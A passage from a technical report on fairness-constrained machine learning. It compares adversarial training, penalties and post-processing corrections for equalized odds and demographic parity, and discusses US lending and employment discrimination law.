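The slack and the bound B are both easy to misread. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the overall rate, so two groups can both be within the slack but on opposite sides of that rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of short descriptions of bias-mitigation tools, warns that the gap between two groups can be twice the slack the developer enters. The proven limit on the remaining violation includes a term of (1 + 2ν)/B, so with B = 1, as in the example, it guarantees nothing. A larger B gives a tighter guarantee, but the worst-case number of rounds grows with the square of B.

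### Training against an adversary

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained a predictor and an adversary together. The adversary receives the predictor's output and guesses the person's group. If the best possible adversary guesses no better with the output than without it, the output contains no information about the group, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome. For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on people whose outcome is positive.

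Write L_P for the predictor's loss and L_A for the adversary's. In outline, the predictor's parameters minimise

L_P − α × L_A

while the adversary's parameters minimise L_A, and α is the strength of the constraint. Zhang and colleagues add one refinement. A step that improves the prediction can also make the group easier to guess, so they remove from each step the part that lies along the adversary's gradient. The method works for any predictor that learns by gradients, including one that predicts an amount instead of a yes or no, and for protected characteristics such as age that don't come in categories.

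They tested it on Adult, a set of American census records, by predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 and aiming for equalized odds between men and women. Accuracy on test data fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The false negative rate fell from 44.9% to 44.6% for women and rose from 36.7% to 43.5% for men. Neither rate still differed significantly between men and women.

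The counts behind these rates are less encouraging. Of the 590 women who earned more than $50,000, the model identified 325 before and 327 after. Of the 3,256 men, it identified 2,062 before and 1,840 after. The true positive rates converged almost entirely because the model missed 222 more high-earning men, so training under a constraint evidently doesn't prevent levelling down.

Training against an adversary can also be unstable. Zhang and colleagues prove that a predictor trained against a strong enough adversary meets the constraint if training converges, but they don't prove that it will. The proof also makes assumptions about the shape of the loss function that they concede don't hold for most neural networks. In their experiments, training at first got stuck, and often produced something closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They solved this by raising α with the square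 root of the number of steps while shrinking the size of each step. They describe adversarial training as "hard to get right and often touchy", because poor settings make it diverge quickly.

### Choosing the strength, the slack and the inputs

The penalty strength has no natural unit, so developers find it by trial. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, trained small networks to predict income from Oklahoma census records, with a penalty on differences between white and non-white people. On validation data, which they kept apart for tuning, five runs at each strength gave these averages:

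| Penalty strength | Loss | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |

The loss before training was about 0.7, so at a strength of 4 the network met the constraint by learning almost nothing. The developer would have had little reason to expect this from the results for strengths of 1 and 2.

With a limit, the developer sets the slack directly and the algorithm finds the multiplier. Kliachkin and colleagues found that the constrained algorithms were less sensitive to their settings than the penalty was to its strength, though this wasn't true of every algorithm on every task. For one algorithm, they couldn't find settings that satisfied the constraint and also brought the Oklahoma loss down to the level of the other methods.

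A slack of zero is rarely possible on a sample. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one group has two positive cases and the other has three. The first group's true positive rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Without randomising, the rates match only when the model approves all the positives or none. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a slack that shrinks as the number of cases grows, typically in proportion to one over its square root, so that smaller groups get more slack.

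The developer must also decide whether to give the model each person's group. Leaving it out doesn't meet the constraint, as an artificial example from Zhang and colleagues shows. The outcome depends on a hidden trait that is higher on average in one group. The model receives the group, r, and a noisy measurement of the trait, u. Ordinary training scores people by roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. Deleting r would still leave u, which is also higher on average in that group. With the adversary, the model learned roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, which uses r to subtract that group's advantage. Zafar and colleagues keep the group out of the finished model because they regard its use in a decision as disparate treatment, which the law also restricts.

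### When only the relaxed constraint holds

Relaxations differ in what they substitute for the yes/no decision. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes two common substitutes. A linear relaxation uses the score itself, and a convex-concave relaxation uses the smaller of the score and zero, so only people the model rejects count, in proportion to how far their scores fall below zero.

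Zero covariance between group membership and signed distance from the decision boundary doesn't guarantee equal approval rates, or vice versa. Suppose that four applicants in group A have distances of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in group B have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero, yet the model approves 75% of A and 25% of B. If the distances are instead 1 and −1 in A and 5 and −1 in B, the model approves half of each group, but the averages are 0 and 2, so the covariance isn't zero. Zafar and colleagues say that equal approval rates make the covariance approximately zero when the training set is large, but this isn't true in general.

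*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives the same constraint in another way and notes that it does not depend on the threshold. A lender could therefore raise or lower its threshold, changing both groups' approval rates, without affecting whether it satisfies the constraint. The constraint does depend on the size of the scores. Dividing every weight in a linear model by ten, including the constant, divides the covariance by ten without changing anyone's decision. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) found that minimising a penalised version of such a relaxation produced a model close to the one with all weights at zero, which is perfectly fair but useless because it makes the same prediction for everyone.

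The same paper found that constraining the actual approval rates produced models that placed many people almost exactly on the threshold, where a slight change in the data reverses the decision. As a result, the models did poorly on new cases.

Kliachkin and colleagues used another stand-in, the difference in average loss between groups. On the Oklahoma data, the algorithm that kept closest to this constraint still had unequal error rates between groups. It scored 0.139 on their measure of departure from equalized odds, compared with 0.124 for ordinary training. Whatever the developer constrains in training, the final check should apply the intended criterion to the model's actual decisions.

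### Constraints met only on the training data

The check also needs people who were not in the training data, because a large neural network can fit its training cases perfectly. It then has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds on those cases and the constraint has nothing left to correct. Its errors on new cases can still be as unequal as they would be without the constraint.

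This is worst when few people have group labels. *FRAPPE* (2023) tested MinDiff, which adds a penalty for group differences to the loss, on the Adult data with group labels for only 0.1% of the training set, a few dozen people. The gap in false positive rates quickly vanished on the training data but kept growing on the test data as training went on. With plenty of labels, the gap was small on both.

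*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) found that constraints could even increase unfairness on test data, and *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same result. Tightening the constraint lowered accuracy further and still didn't fix the problem. Where a constraint did work on new data, it sometimes increased unfairness between other groups. On a set of chest X-rays, for example, a penalty for unequal loss narrowed the gap between the sexes but widened the gap between age groups.

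*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) found that MinDiff improved fairness in small networks but was likely to be ineffective in networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly. Adding standard precautions against overfitting, such as early stopping or a penalty on large weights, made the large networks fairer than the small ones. The natural time to stop training is when the gap between groups starts to rise on held-out data, which requires group labels for that data too. This may still fail, since *Technical Challenges* reports that tuning fairness on a held-out set did not produce fair results on the test set.

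### Constrained deep networks in 2025 and 2026

Some of these failures come from the data, but the algorithms are also at fault. A deep network's loss has many valleys and sharp corners, and the computer estimates both the loss and the constraint from mini-batches, small random samples that it draws at each step. Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed the available algorithms and found none with a proof of convergence under all these conditions, so they tested several that came close. One checks the constraint at each step, then reduces the violation if there is one and the loss if there isn't. Another is a smoothed version of the Lagrangian method. It raises the multiplier in proportion to the violation measured on the mini-batch, and then moves the parameters to reduce

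loss + multiplier × violation + (ρ/2) × violation²

while holding them near a running average of their recent values.

In *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026) proposed a successor that passes the violation through a curve that steepens as the violation grows. Random overestimates of the violation therefore raise the curve's output more than equal underestimates lower it. As a result, mini-batch noise makes the constraint stricter than the developer specified, by at most the variance divided by twice the product of the batch size and a scale setting *p*. The stricter constraint is safer but somewhat reduces accuracy.

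The new method still does not guarantee that the constraint will be met. Bosák and colleagues constructed a network with two parameters on which it and the leading alternatives all fail, and can end up arbitrarily far from any acceptable solution. The example is extreme, but the network is too small for its size to explain the failure.

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) guarantees the constraint by making the correction part of the network. The final layer replaces each batch of scores with the closest scores that satisfy the constraint, and the rest of the network learns with that layer in place. Suppose a batch has scores of 0.8 and 0.6 in group A and 0.5 and 0.3 in group B, and the group averages may differ by at most 0.1. The layer lowers both of A's scores by 0.1 and raises both of B's by 0.1.

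The guarantee covers average scores, so the rates of yes/no decisions can still differ between groups. The layer also requires each person's group at decision time, and an applicant's score depends on who else is in the batch. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues let individual batches miss the target and adjust a penalty over time so that the long-run average violation falls within the slack. The approach suits demographic parity best, because equalized odds depends on people's true outcomes, which aren't known when the decision is made.

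Other recent work changes what the developer measures. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, worry that a model could have equal error rates but rely on different features for different groups. They compute how much each feature contributes to a person's score relative to the average member of each group with the same outcome, and penalise the difference:

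minimise prediction loss + λ₁ × difference in explanations + λ₂ × ordinary fairness penalty

In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) work with data that lack group labels. They use related features to estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group, then remove from all the features whatever those probabilities predict. Finally, they penalise any remaining link between the predictions and the estimated groups. The accuracy of the estimates limits how fair the result can be.

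### Why exact training is hard

The exact problem is hard even for linear models, apart from the difficulties caused by sharp corners and mini-batches. Woodworth and colleagues studied how long it takes to find a predictor whose gaps in error rates are less than 1/8 and whose loss is less than 1/8 above that of the best linear predictor whose yes/no decisions satisfy equalized odds. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, given a standard assumption about the hardness of certain logic puzzles.

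Computer scientists already had evidence that, for some data, finding a rule that predicts better than chance is infeasible, even though a good linear rule exists. In their proof, Woodworth and colleagues make such data the first group. They add a second group with only two kinds of people, in proportions chosen so that a predictor with low loss and nearly equal error rates must also predict well in the first group. An efficient method for fair training would therefore solve a problem that the evidence suggests is infeasible.

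Real data may be much easier than this, but the result still applies to the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues. The reduction assumes that the learner finds the best weighted classifier in every round, which is itself intractable for many kinds of model. In practice, Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and decision trees, which only approximate the best one.

Woodworth and colleagues' answer is to ask for less. Equalized odds says that, once the outcome is known, the score carries no further information about the group. Their second-moment relaxation, which they call equalized correlations, requires this only of covariances:

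cov(score, group) × var(outcome) = cov(score, outcome) × cov(outcome, group)

Suppose that the base rates of two groups differ by 20 percentage points and that people with positive outcomes score 0.4 higher on average than people with negative ones. The relaxation then allows the groups' average scores to differ by at most 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. For a linear predictor, this is a single linear constraint, so training is easy. If the features, group and outcome are jointly normal, the relaxation is equivalent to equalized odds for linear predictors. Otherwise it is generally weaker, and a predictor can satisfy it even though its error rates differ between the groups. With squared-error loss, a developer can also obtain the best linear predictor that satisfies the relaxation by correcting the best unconstrained one, without using the features again.

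### Constrain first, then correct

For full equalized odds, Woodworth and colleagues recommend both constraining training and correcting the model afterwards, because correction alone does badly in some cases. The developer splits the data in half and uses the first half to train the model to minimise error while allowing only small gaps in error rates between groups. The developer then uses the second half to apply the correction of Hardt and colleagues to the model's yes/no decisions.

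Training alone isn't enough, because it can leave a larger gap on new people when the family of models is more complex. The correction sets only two numbers for each group, so it has little room to overfit. With both steps, the limit on the final gap depends on how many people the data contain from the rarest combination of group and outcome, rather than on the model's complexity. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

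The correction reduces accuracy only slightly if training has left small gaps. Woodworth and colleagues prove that removing a gap of α adds at most α to the error rate, so a model with gaps of 0.05 after training loses at most five percentage points of accuracy. The developer can also repeat the correction as new outcomes arrive, without retraining the model.

Up to constant factors, no procedure can guarantee more from the same amount of data. But the proof assumes that the first step finds the exact optimum, which the hardness result rules out for most models of interest. A developer would have to use a relaxation or the reweighting method for the first step and rely on the second to remove any remaining violation of the constraint. As with any correction made after training, the lender must then know each applicant's group and may have to decide some cases at random.

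## When the two routes lead to the same predictor

Woodworth and colleagues recommend constraining a model before correcting it, because correction alone can do badly. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that correction alone can be optimal. The two results are compatible because they concern corrections with different inputs. A correction based on each person's true probability of a positive outcome performs as well as training under the constraint, but one based on a yes-or-no prediction, or on a score that omits useful information, can be no better than a coin flip.

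### Why the score and the group are enough

The theorem concerns yes/no outcomes and any criterion that depends only on people's groups, outcomes and decisions. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all qualify. Hardt and colleagues prove that, among all predictors that meet the criterion, there is one with the lowest expected loss that uses only the Bayes-optimal score and the person's group. This holds however the developer weighs false positives and false negatives.

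The proof replaces one rule with another. Suppose the scores of the lender with the three-value model are Bayes-optimal, so each of the 300 applicants in group A who score 60% has a 60% chance of repaying. A rival rule uses the whole file and approves 120 of them, perhaps those who have held their jobs longest. Their chance of repaying is 60% whatever else is in the file, so on average 72 of the 120 repay and 48 default. Approving 120 of the 300 at random, without using the files, gives the same averages.

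The lender can do the same at every score in each group, always keeping the rival's approval rate. The new rule then has the same true and false positive rates as the rival in every group, so it has the same expected loss and meets the criterion if the rival does. This works for any rival, including the best model that constrained training could produce, so some correction of the score always performs as well as that model.

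The lender can find the best correction directly with the linear program described earlier. These lotteries only show that a good correction exists, so the lender doesn't have to hold them all.

This equivalence depends on the rest of the file containing no information about repayment once the score and the group are known. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that 150 of the 300 applicants have an 80% chance of repaying and the other 150 have a 40% chance. The score of 60% is still calibrated, since 120 + 60 = 180 of them repay. Constrained training can produce a rule that uses the file to approve only the better 150, of whom 120 repay and 30 default. No correction of the score can match this, because all 300 have the same score and the lender would have to choose 150 at random, of whom 90 repay and 60 default.

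The theorem also doesn't cover criteria that refer to people's features. Popoola and Sheppard's penalty on differences in explanations is an example, because replacing a decision based on a person's file with a lottery changes how much each feature contributes.

### What an imperfect score costs

In practice nobody has the true probabilities, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the damage from using an estimate. For a loss between 0 and 1,

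loss of corrected predictor ≤ loss of best fair predictor + 2√2 × d

Among the people in one group with one outcome, the share whose estimated score is above some threshold may differ from the share whose true probability is above it. The largest such difference, over all groups, outcomes and thresholds, is d.

The bound comes from the geometry of the ROC plot. If both rates change by at most d, a point on a group's curve moves by at most √2 × d. The groups' points may move in different directions, but Hardt and colleagues show that the groups still share a point within 2d of the best one. Moving that far changes the loss by at most √2 times the distance, which gives the bound of 2√2 × d. With d = 0.02, the corrected predictor's loss is at most 0.057 above the optimum.

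For the plain error rate, the limit can be tighter. Woodworth and colleagues bound how much their own correction raises the error by giving every group the highest false positive rate and the lowest true positive rate found in any group. Doing the same here changes each rate by at most d, so the error rate rises by at most d, or two percentage points in the example.

The distance d compares distributions, so the estimate can be wrong about many individuals and still have a small d. A developer can't measure d without knowing the true probabilities. The bound is a good reason to train the most accurate score possible, but it can't be used to certify a particular model.

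*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) gives a similar bound for demographic parity, based on the average absolute difference between the score and the true probability. It also shows that a developer who recalibrates the score within each group and then corrects it gets the best rule derivable from that score. But recalibration can't restore a distinction the score has lost. The pooled score of 60%, for example, is already calibrated, so recalibrating it would change nothing.

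A developer can instead aim for a condition stronger than calibration but weaker than matching the true probabilities. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, start from a list of groups and a class of models, such as all small decision trees. Roughly, a score is multicalibrated if it is right on average among people who have the same score, belong to the same listed group and get the same decision from any given model in the class. Suppose one model in the class approves the 150 applicants with an 80% chance of repaying and rejects the others. Those 150 have a score of 60% but 80% of them repay, so the score isn't multicalibrated and the developer has to improve it.

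Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that correcting a multicalibrated score gives a predictor about as accurate as the best fair model in the class. The correction handles overlapping groups, such as those defined by race and by sex, with one parameter for each group instead of a separate threshold for every combination. Producing the score takes about as much data and computation as solving one constrained training problem, but the developer can reuse the score for other criteria and other amounts of slack, whereas constrained training would need a new run for each. A developer who may have to change the constraint later therefore has a strong reason to leave it out of training.

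### How training arrives at thresholds

The same equivalence appears from the training side. In the earlier example of retraining under equal opportunity, the first update put a weight of 0.75 on repayers in group a, 2 on repayers in group b and 1 on all defaulters. Suppose that the learner knows each applicant's group and true probability of repaying, p. If w is the weight on repayers in the applicant's group, rejecting the applicant has an expected cost of p × w, and approving has an expected cost of 1 − p. Approval is cheaper when

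p × w > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1/(1 + w)

The threshold is therefore 1/1.75 = 0.571 in group a and 1/3 = 0.333 in group b. Without the constraint, w would be 1 and both thresholds would be 0.5. Constrained training has produced a separate threshold for each group, and the developer could have applied these thresholds to the unconstrained score without retraining.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive the general form. Let π be the share of all applicants who belong to a given group and would repay, and let λ be the multiplier on the gap in true positive rates. The best thresholds under equal opportunity are

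π_a/(2π_a − λ) in group a and π_b/(2π_b + λ) in group b

In the example, π_a is 0.4, π_b is 0.1 and λ is 0.1, which gives 0.571 and 0.333 again. As λ rises from zero, the gap narrows and the error rate rises, so the developer stops raising λ as soon as the gap is within the slack. The rules produced as λ rises make up the Pareto frontier, the set of models that can't be improved on accuracy or fairness without getting worse on the other.

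The multiplier is also the rate at which accuracy falls as the gap narrows at each point on the frontier. At λ = 0.1, narrowing the gap by another percentage point lowers accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. Zeng and colleagues prove that this rate never falls as the gap closes, so removing the last few points of a gap usually lowers accuracy the most.

Equalized odds also puts a weight, v, on defaulters, so the threshold becomes v/(v + w). When the model predicts one group much better than another, both weights can fall to zero in the better-predicted group. This happens in the two-triangle example under exact equalized odds. The training objective is then the same whatever the model decides in group A, so the developer has to randomise to bring A to B's point, as when correcting the outputs.

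Zeng and colleagues also reach these thresholds by changing the data before training. In the example, the developer would keep three-quarters of the repayers in group a, include each repayer in group b twice, and train an ordinary model on the result. With enough data and a flexible enough model, all three routes lead to the same predictor.

If the lender can't use group labels when it decides, the best threshold varies by applicant. Suppose it wants demographic parity between two groups of equal size, with λ = 0.1. With labels, the thresholds would be 0.6 for the group with the higher approval rate and 0.4 for the other. Without labels, the threshold is 0.4 + 0.2q, where q is the probability, given the rest of the file, that the applicant belongs to the first group. An applicant with q = 0.7 needs a score above 0.54. The correction needs a second model to estimate q.

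*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) finds that thresholds of this kind are also optimal when there are several sensitive features, and that a developer can reach them by weighting cases in training or by adjusting the scores afterwards. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) build two methods for outcomes with more than two categories. One retrains the model with new weights, and the other adjusts a trained model's probabilities. Neither needs group labels at decision time, and both converge to the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

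### When the correction sees only yes or no

The first counterexample from Woodworth and colleagues shows what happens if the developer discards the scores. Each person has a group label and one other feature, and each of these is either 0 or 1. Of 1,000 people, half have a positive outcome. The group label matches the outcome for 90% of people, and the feature matches it for 80%. Among people with the same outcome, the label and the feature are independent.

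| Group | Feature | Positive outcomes | Negative outcomes | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 360 | 10 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 40 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 90 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 360 | 0.03 |

The most accurate classifier predicts yes whenever the probability is above a half. It therefore ignores the feature and predicts yes for everyone in group 1 and no for everyone in group 0. It makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 0.1. But its true and false positive rates are both 1 in group 1 and both 0 in group 0, which violates equalized odds by the largest possible amount.

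A correction can now use only the classifier's decision and the group, and everyone in a group has the same decision. It can therefore only give a positive decision to a random share of each group, and equalized odds requires that share to be the same in both groups. Since half the population has a positive outcome, the error rate is 0.5 whatever the share.

A classifier that ignored the group and followed the feature would have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, so it would satisfy equalized odds with an error rate of 0.2. Training under the constraint could find this classifier, but correcting the original decisions cannot produce it, because those decisions do not depend on the feature.

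The problem disappears if the developer keeps the scores. In group 1 they are 0.97 and 0.69, so with a threshold of 0.8 the predictor outputs yes only for people who have the feature. In group 0 they are 0.31 and 0.03, and a threshold of 0.2 has the same effect. The corrected predictor then equals the feature and has an error rate of 0.2. This is the lowest error rate that equalized odds allows here, so constrained training could do no better.

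How the developer trained the model therefore matters even if the model outputs a number. Woodworth and colleagues show that the same failure occurs with hinge loss, which support vector machines use. The best predictor for hinge loss outputs only −1 or 1 in this example, so it discards the probabilities too. Strictly convex losses, whose curves have no straight segments, avoid the problem if the model is flexible enough. They include squared error and the usual loss for logistic regression. Globus-Harris and colleagues take the counterexample as a reason to correct scores instead of classifiers, which seems the right conclusion.

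### When the score has lost the useful feature

Woodworth and colleagues' second counterexample is harder to avoid. The population is the same and the developer keeps the scores, but the model can use only one input. Such limits are common because they make models simpler and less likely to overfit.

Ordinary training with squared error produces a model that uses the group label, which is a better predictor than the feature. The model gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.9 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.1, for an average squared error of 0.09. A model that used the feature instead would give scores of 0.8 and 0.2, for an average squared error of 0.16. This second model satisfies equalized odds, so constrained training would produce it.

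Once training has picked the group label over the feature, everyone in a group has the same score, so no threshold can recover the feature's information. The best correction gives everybody a score of 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. As yes/no decisions, the corrected predictions are wrong half the time, compared with 20% of the time for predictions based on the feature.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The original model is 90% accurate and perfectly calibrated in both groups, since 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 have positive outcomes. But it isn't multicalibrated for any class that includes the feature, because 97% of people in group 1 with the feature have positive outcomes.

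The same thing can happen without an explicit limit on the number of inputs. Woodworth and colleagues also consider a linear model whose weights can have absolute values adding up to at most 0.3. Developers often limit weights in this way, which tends to push the less useful ones to zero. In this example, training puts the whole 0.3 on the group label. The scores are 0.65 for one group and 0.35 for the other, and again the correction can only produce a constant.

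Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers generally need to account for fairness during training. That conclusion is reasonable for a model that has to stay simple. If the model doesn't have to stay simple, removing the limit is easier. A logistic regression with both inputs would reproduce all four probabilities in the table, and the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 would work again. The example is artificial, and experiments are needed to determine whether real datasets behave like it.

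### Training or correcting with every feature

*Attainability and Optimality* proves that, with the same loss and the same equalized-odds constraint, the best model trained on all the features does at least as well as the best correction of an unconstrained classifier. This general result appears to favour training. A corrected classifier must treat people alike if they share a group and an original decision. A model trained under the constraint can treat them differently, so it can reach every pair of error rates that the correction can, and possibly others. In the first counterexample, the correction can reach only the diagonal of the ROC plot, but training can also reach (0.2, 0.8).

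This doesn't contradict Hardt and colleagues, because the result applies to corrections of yes/no decisions. The paper makes this point and accepts that correcting the Bayes-optimal score is optimal. The result also compares the best possible model of each kind, and the models developers get fall short of these. Constrained training may end far from its optimum, for the reasons given in the previous section.

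A correction doesn't have to ignore the features, though. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, the published version of the 2023 paper that tested MinDiff, turn a training penalty into a correction of the outputs. They leave the original model f(x) alone and train a second, usually much smaller model T(x), which they add to it:

corrected score = f(x) + T(x)

They choose T to minimise

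average difference between corrected and original scores + λ × fairness penalty

The developer can use any penalty that they would use in training. For classification, the addition is made to the score before the model converts it to a probability.

For generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, Ţifrea and colleagues prove that this objective differs from the ordinary penalised training objective only by a constant. Both routes therefore have the same solution at every penalty strength. In linear regression, this is because any model's squared error equals the best model's squared error plus the average squared difference between their predictions. The best model's error is fixed, so minimising error plus a penalty is the same as minimising the average squared difference from the best model's predictions plus that penalty.

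This kind of correction can work in the second counterexample if T has access to both inputs. With a linear T, squared differences and a very strong penalty for violating equalized odds, the corrected score is about 0.69 for people with the feature and 0.31 for people without it. A threshold of 0.5 then gives the same decisions as the feature. The correction can recover the feature because it reads the file again, which Hardt and colleagues' derived predictors don't do.

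The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in experiments the corrections produced much the same trade-offs as the training methods they came from. Ţifrea and colleagues tested three penalties, each for a different fairness criterion. On the Adult dataset, a linear correction matched MinDiff even though the original model was a neural network with three hidden layers. On the COMPAS dataset, the learned correction was strongly correlated not only with race but also with features that predict reoffending, such as the number of prior offences.

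In the earlier test with very few group labels, constrained training and the correction could both reduce the gap in false positive rates to the same low level, but only the correction kept its predictions accurate. A small T is less likely to overfit, and the original model can still learn from the people without group labels.

### A checklist

A developer can use these checks to find out whether training under the constraint could produce a better predictor than correcting an existing model.

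1. Find out whether the criterion depends only on groups, outcomes and decisions. If it also refers to people's features, the optimality theorem doesn't apply.
2. Get the scores. If a vendor supplies only a yes or no, ask for the number behind it, because a correction of the decisions alone may be far from the best fair predictor.
3. Check the training loss. A flexible model trained with squared error or logistic loss estimates probabilities. One trained with hinge loss may not, even if its output is a number.
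4. Plot a separate ROC curve for each group. If a group's curve is close to the diagonal, its scores barely distinguish positive from negative cases, and no choice of thresholds will help. The overall accuracy can still be high, as in the second counterexample.
5. Test whether the score has lost information. In each group, train one model to predict the outcome from the score alone and another from the score plus the rest of the file, then compare them on new cases. If the second is clearly better, improve the original score by adding features or loosening limits on the model. If that isn't possible, use constrained training or a correction that reads the file. A negative result is weaker evidence, since the second model may have missed something.
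6. Check whether group labels will be available for new applicants. If they won't, separate thresholds for each group are impossible, and the correction will need an estimate of group membership or a model like T.

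## Which route is open: group labels, the law and access to the model

Only one of the two routes may be available to a developer, even if the other would be more accurate. The developer first has to check whether it has group labels for past cases, whether it is allowed to use a new applicant's group when it makes a decision, and whether it can retrain the model.

All the usual methods need group labels for at least some past cases, because measuring a gap between groups requires knowing who belongs to which. American lenders often lack these labels. *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's overview of the federal credit regulation, lists both limits on collecting such information and cases where lenders must collect it. Mortgage lenders have to ask applicants about race and sex, while credit card companies generally may not.

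| Situation | Constrained training | Separate thresholds | Correction that reads the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for past and new cases, model can be retrained | Open | Open | Open |
| Labels for past cases only, model can be retrained | Open | Closed | Open |
| Labels for past and new cases, vendor returns only scores | Closed | Open | Open if the buyer holds the files |
| Labels for past cases only, vendor returns only scores | Closed | Closed | Open if the buyer holds the files |
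| No labels | Needs estimated groups | Needs estimated groups | Needs estimated groups |

A company that buys its model can still be liable for the results. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told employers that they may be responsible for a hiring tool even if a vendor designed it. The commission took the guidance off its website in January 2025, but Title VII still applies. Buyers who adjust a vendor's scores should repeat the adjustment after every update, because thresholds chosen for the old scores may not equalise anything on the new ones.

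### Treating people by group and producing unequal results

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means deciding differently about people because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. A rule has a disparate impact if it doesn't mention groups but disadvantages one of them without a good enough reason.

The lender that approved everyone scoring above 80% risked only a claim of disparate impact. Suppose it now keeps that threshold for group A but lowers it to 50% for group B. Two applicants who both score 60% get different decisions solely because of their group. This is a very clear case of disparate treatment, so the lender has replaced the risk of a disparate impact claim with a more direct legal risk.

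The same dispute arose in employment testing in the 1980s, when the US Employment Service, part of the Labor Department, converted job seekers' scores on an aptitude test into percentiles within their own racial group. An employer who took everyone above the 80th percentile was in effect applying a different threshold to each group's raw scores. *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter in a 1989 National Research Council report, discusses how the Labor and Justice Departments reached opposite conclusions about whether this was legal and fair.

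Congress ended the practice in 1991 by amending Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Section 703(l) now forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model's score counts as a test result, the ban rules out separate thresholds by group. It is harder to argue that the ban covers constrained training, because the employer applies one scoring rule to everybody and never alters a score.

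Scholars disagree about how much protection that gives. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because its results differed by race. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues concluded from the case that designing a model to be fair from the start is safer than correcting it after seeing the outcome. Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the decision doesn't stop an employer from auditing a model and revising it for future applicants. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova, in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018), doubted that leaving the group out of the finished model makes much moral difference, since the model can still treat groups differently through features correlated with group membership.

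This difference between the routes is therefore a reason to prefer constrained training where the law is strict. It does not guarantee that constrained training is lawful, because a developer who picks a model for its effect on racial groups has still taken race into account.

### Credit law after 2025

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. From the 1970s, federal regulators interpreted it to cover disparate impact as well. In April 2025 an executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), under which the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The bureau reasoned that the Act's text, unlike that of the employment and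 housing laws, doesn't refer to the effects of a lender's actions. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the rule takes effect on July 21, 2026, and considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

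The CFPB worried that disparate-impact liability leads lenders to consider prohibited characteristics when developing their policies, which it regards as contrary to the Act's purpose. Training a credit model with racial labels looks like an example of this, even if the finished model never receives anyone's race. This concern does not itself ban such training, but lenders can no longer assume that the federal regulator will see it as good practice.

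The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who can join special credit programmes. Lenders could previously run these programmes for people who probably wouldn't get credit under their ordinary standards, and could require participants to share a characteristic such as race or sex. For participants, such a programme worked much like a lower threshold.

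Lenders can still face disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans, and states can enforce their own laws. A mortgage lender might therefore have to avoid both unequal results and unequal treatment, while federal law may now give a credit card company little reason to worry about unequal results.

### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

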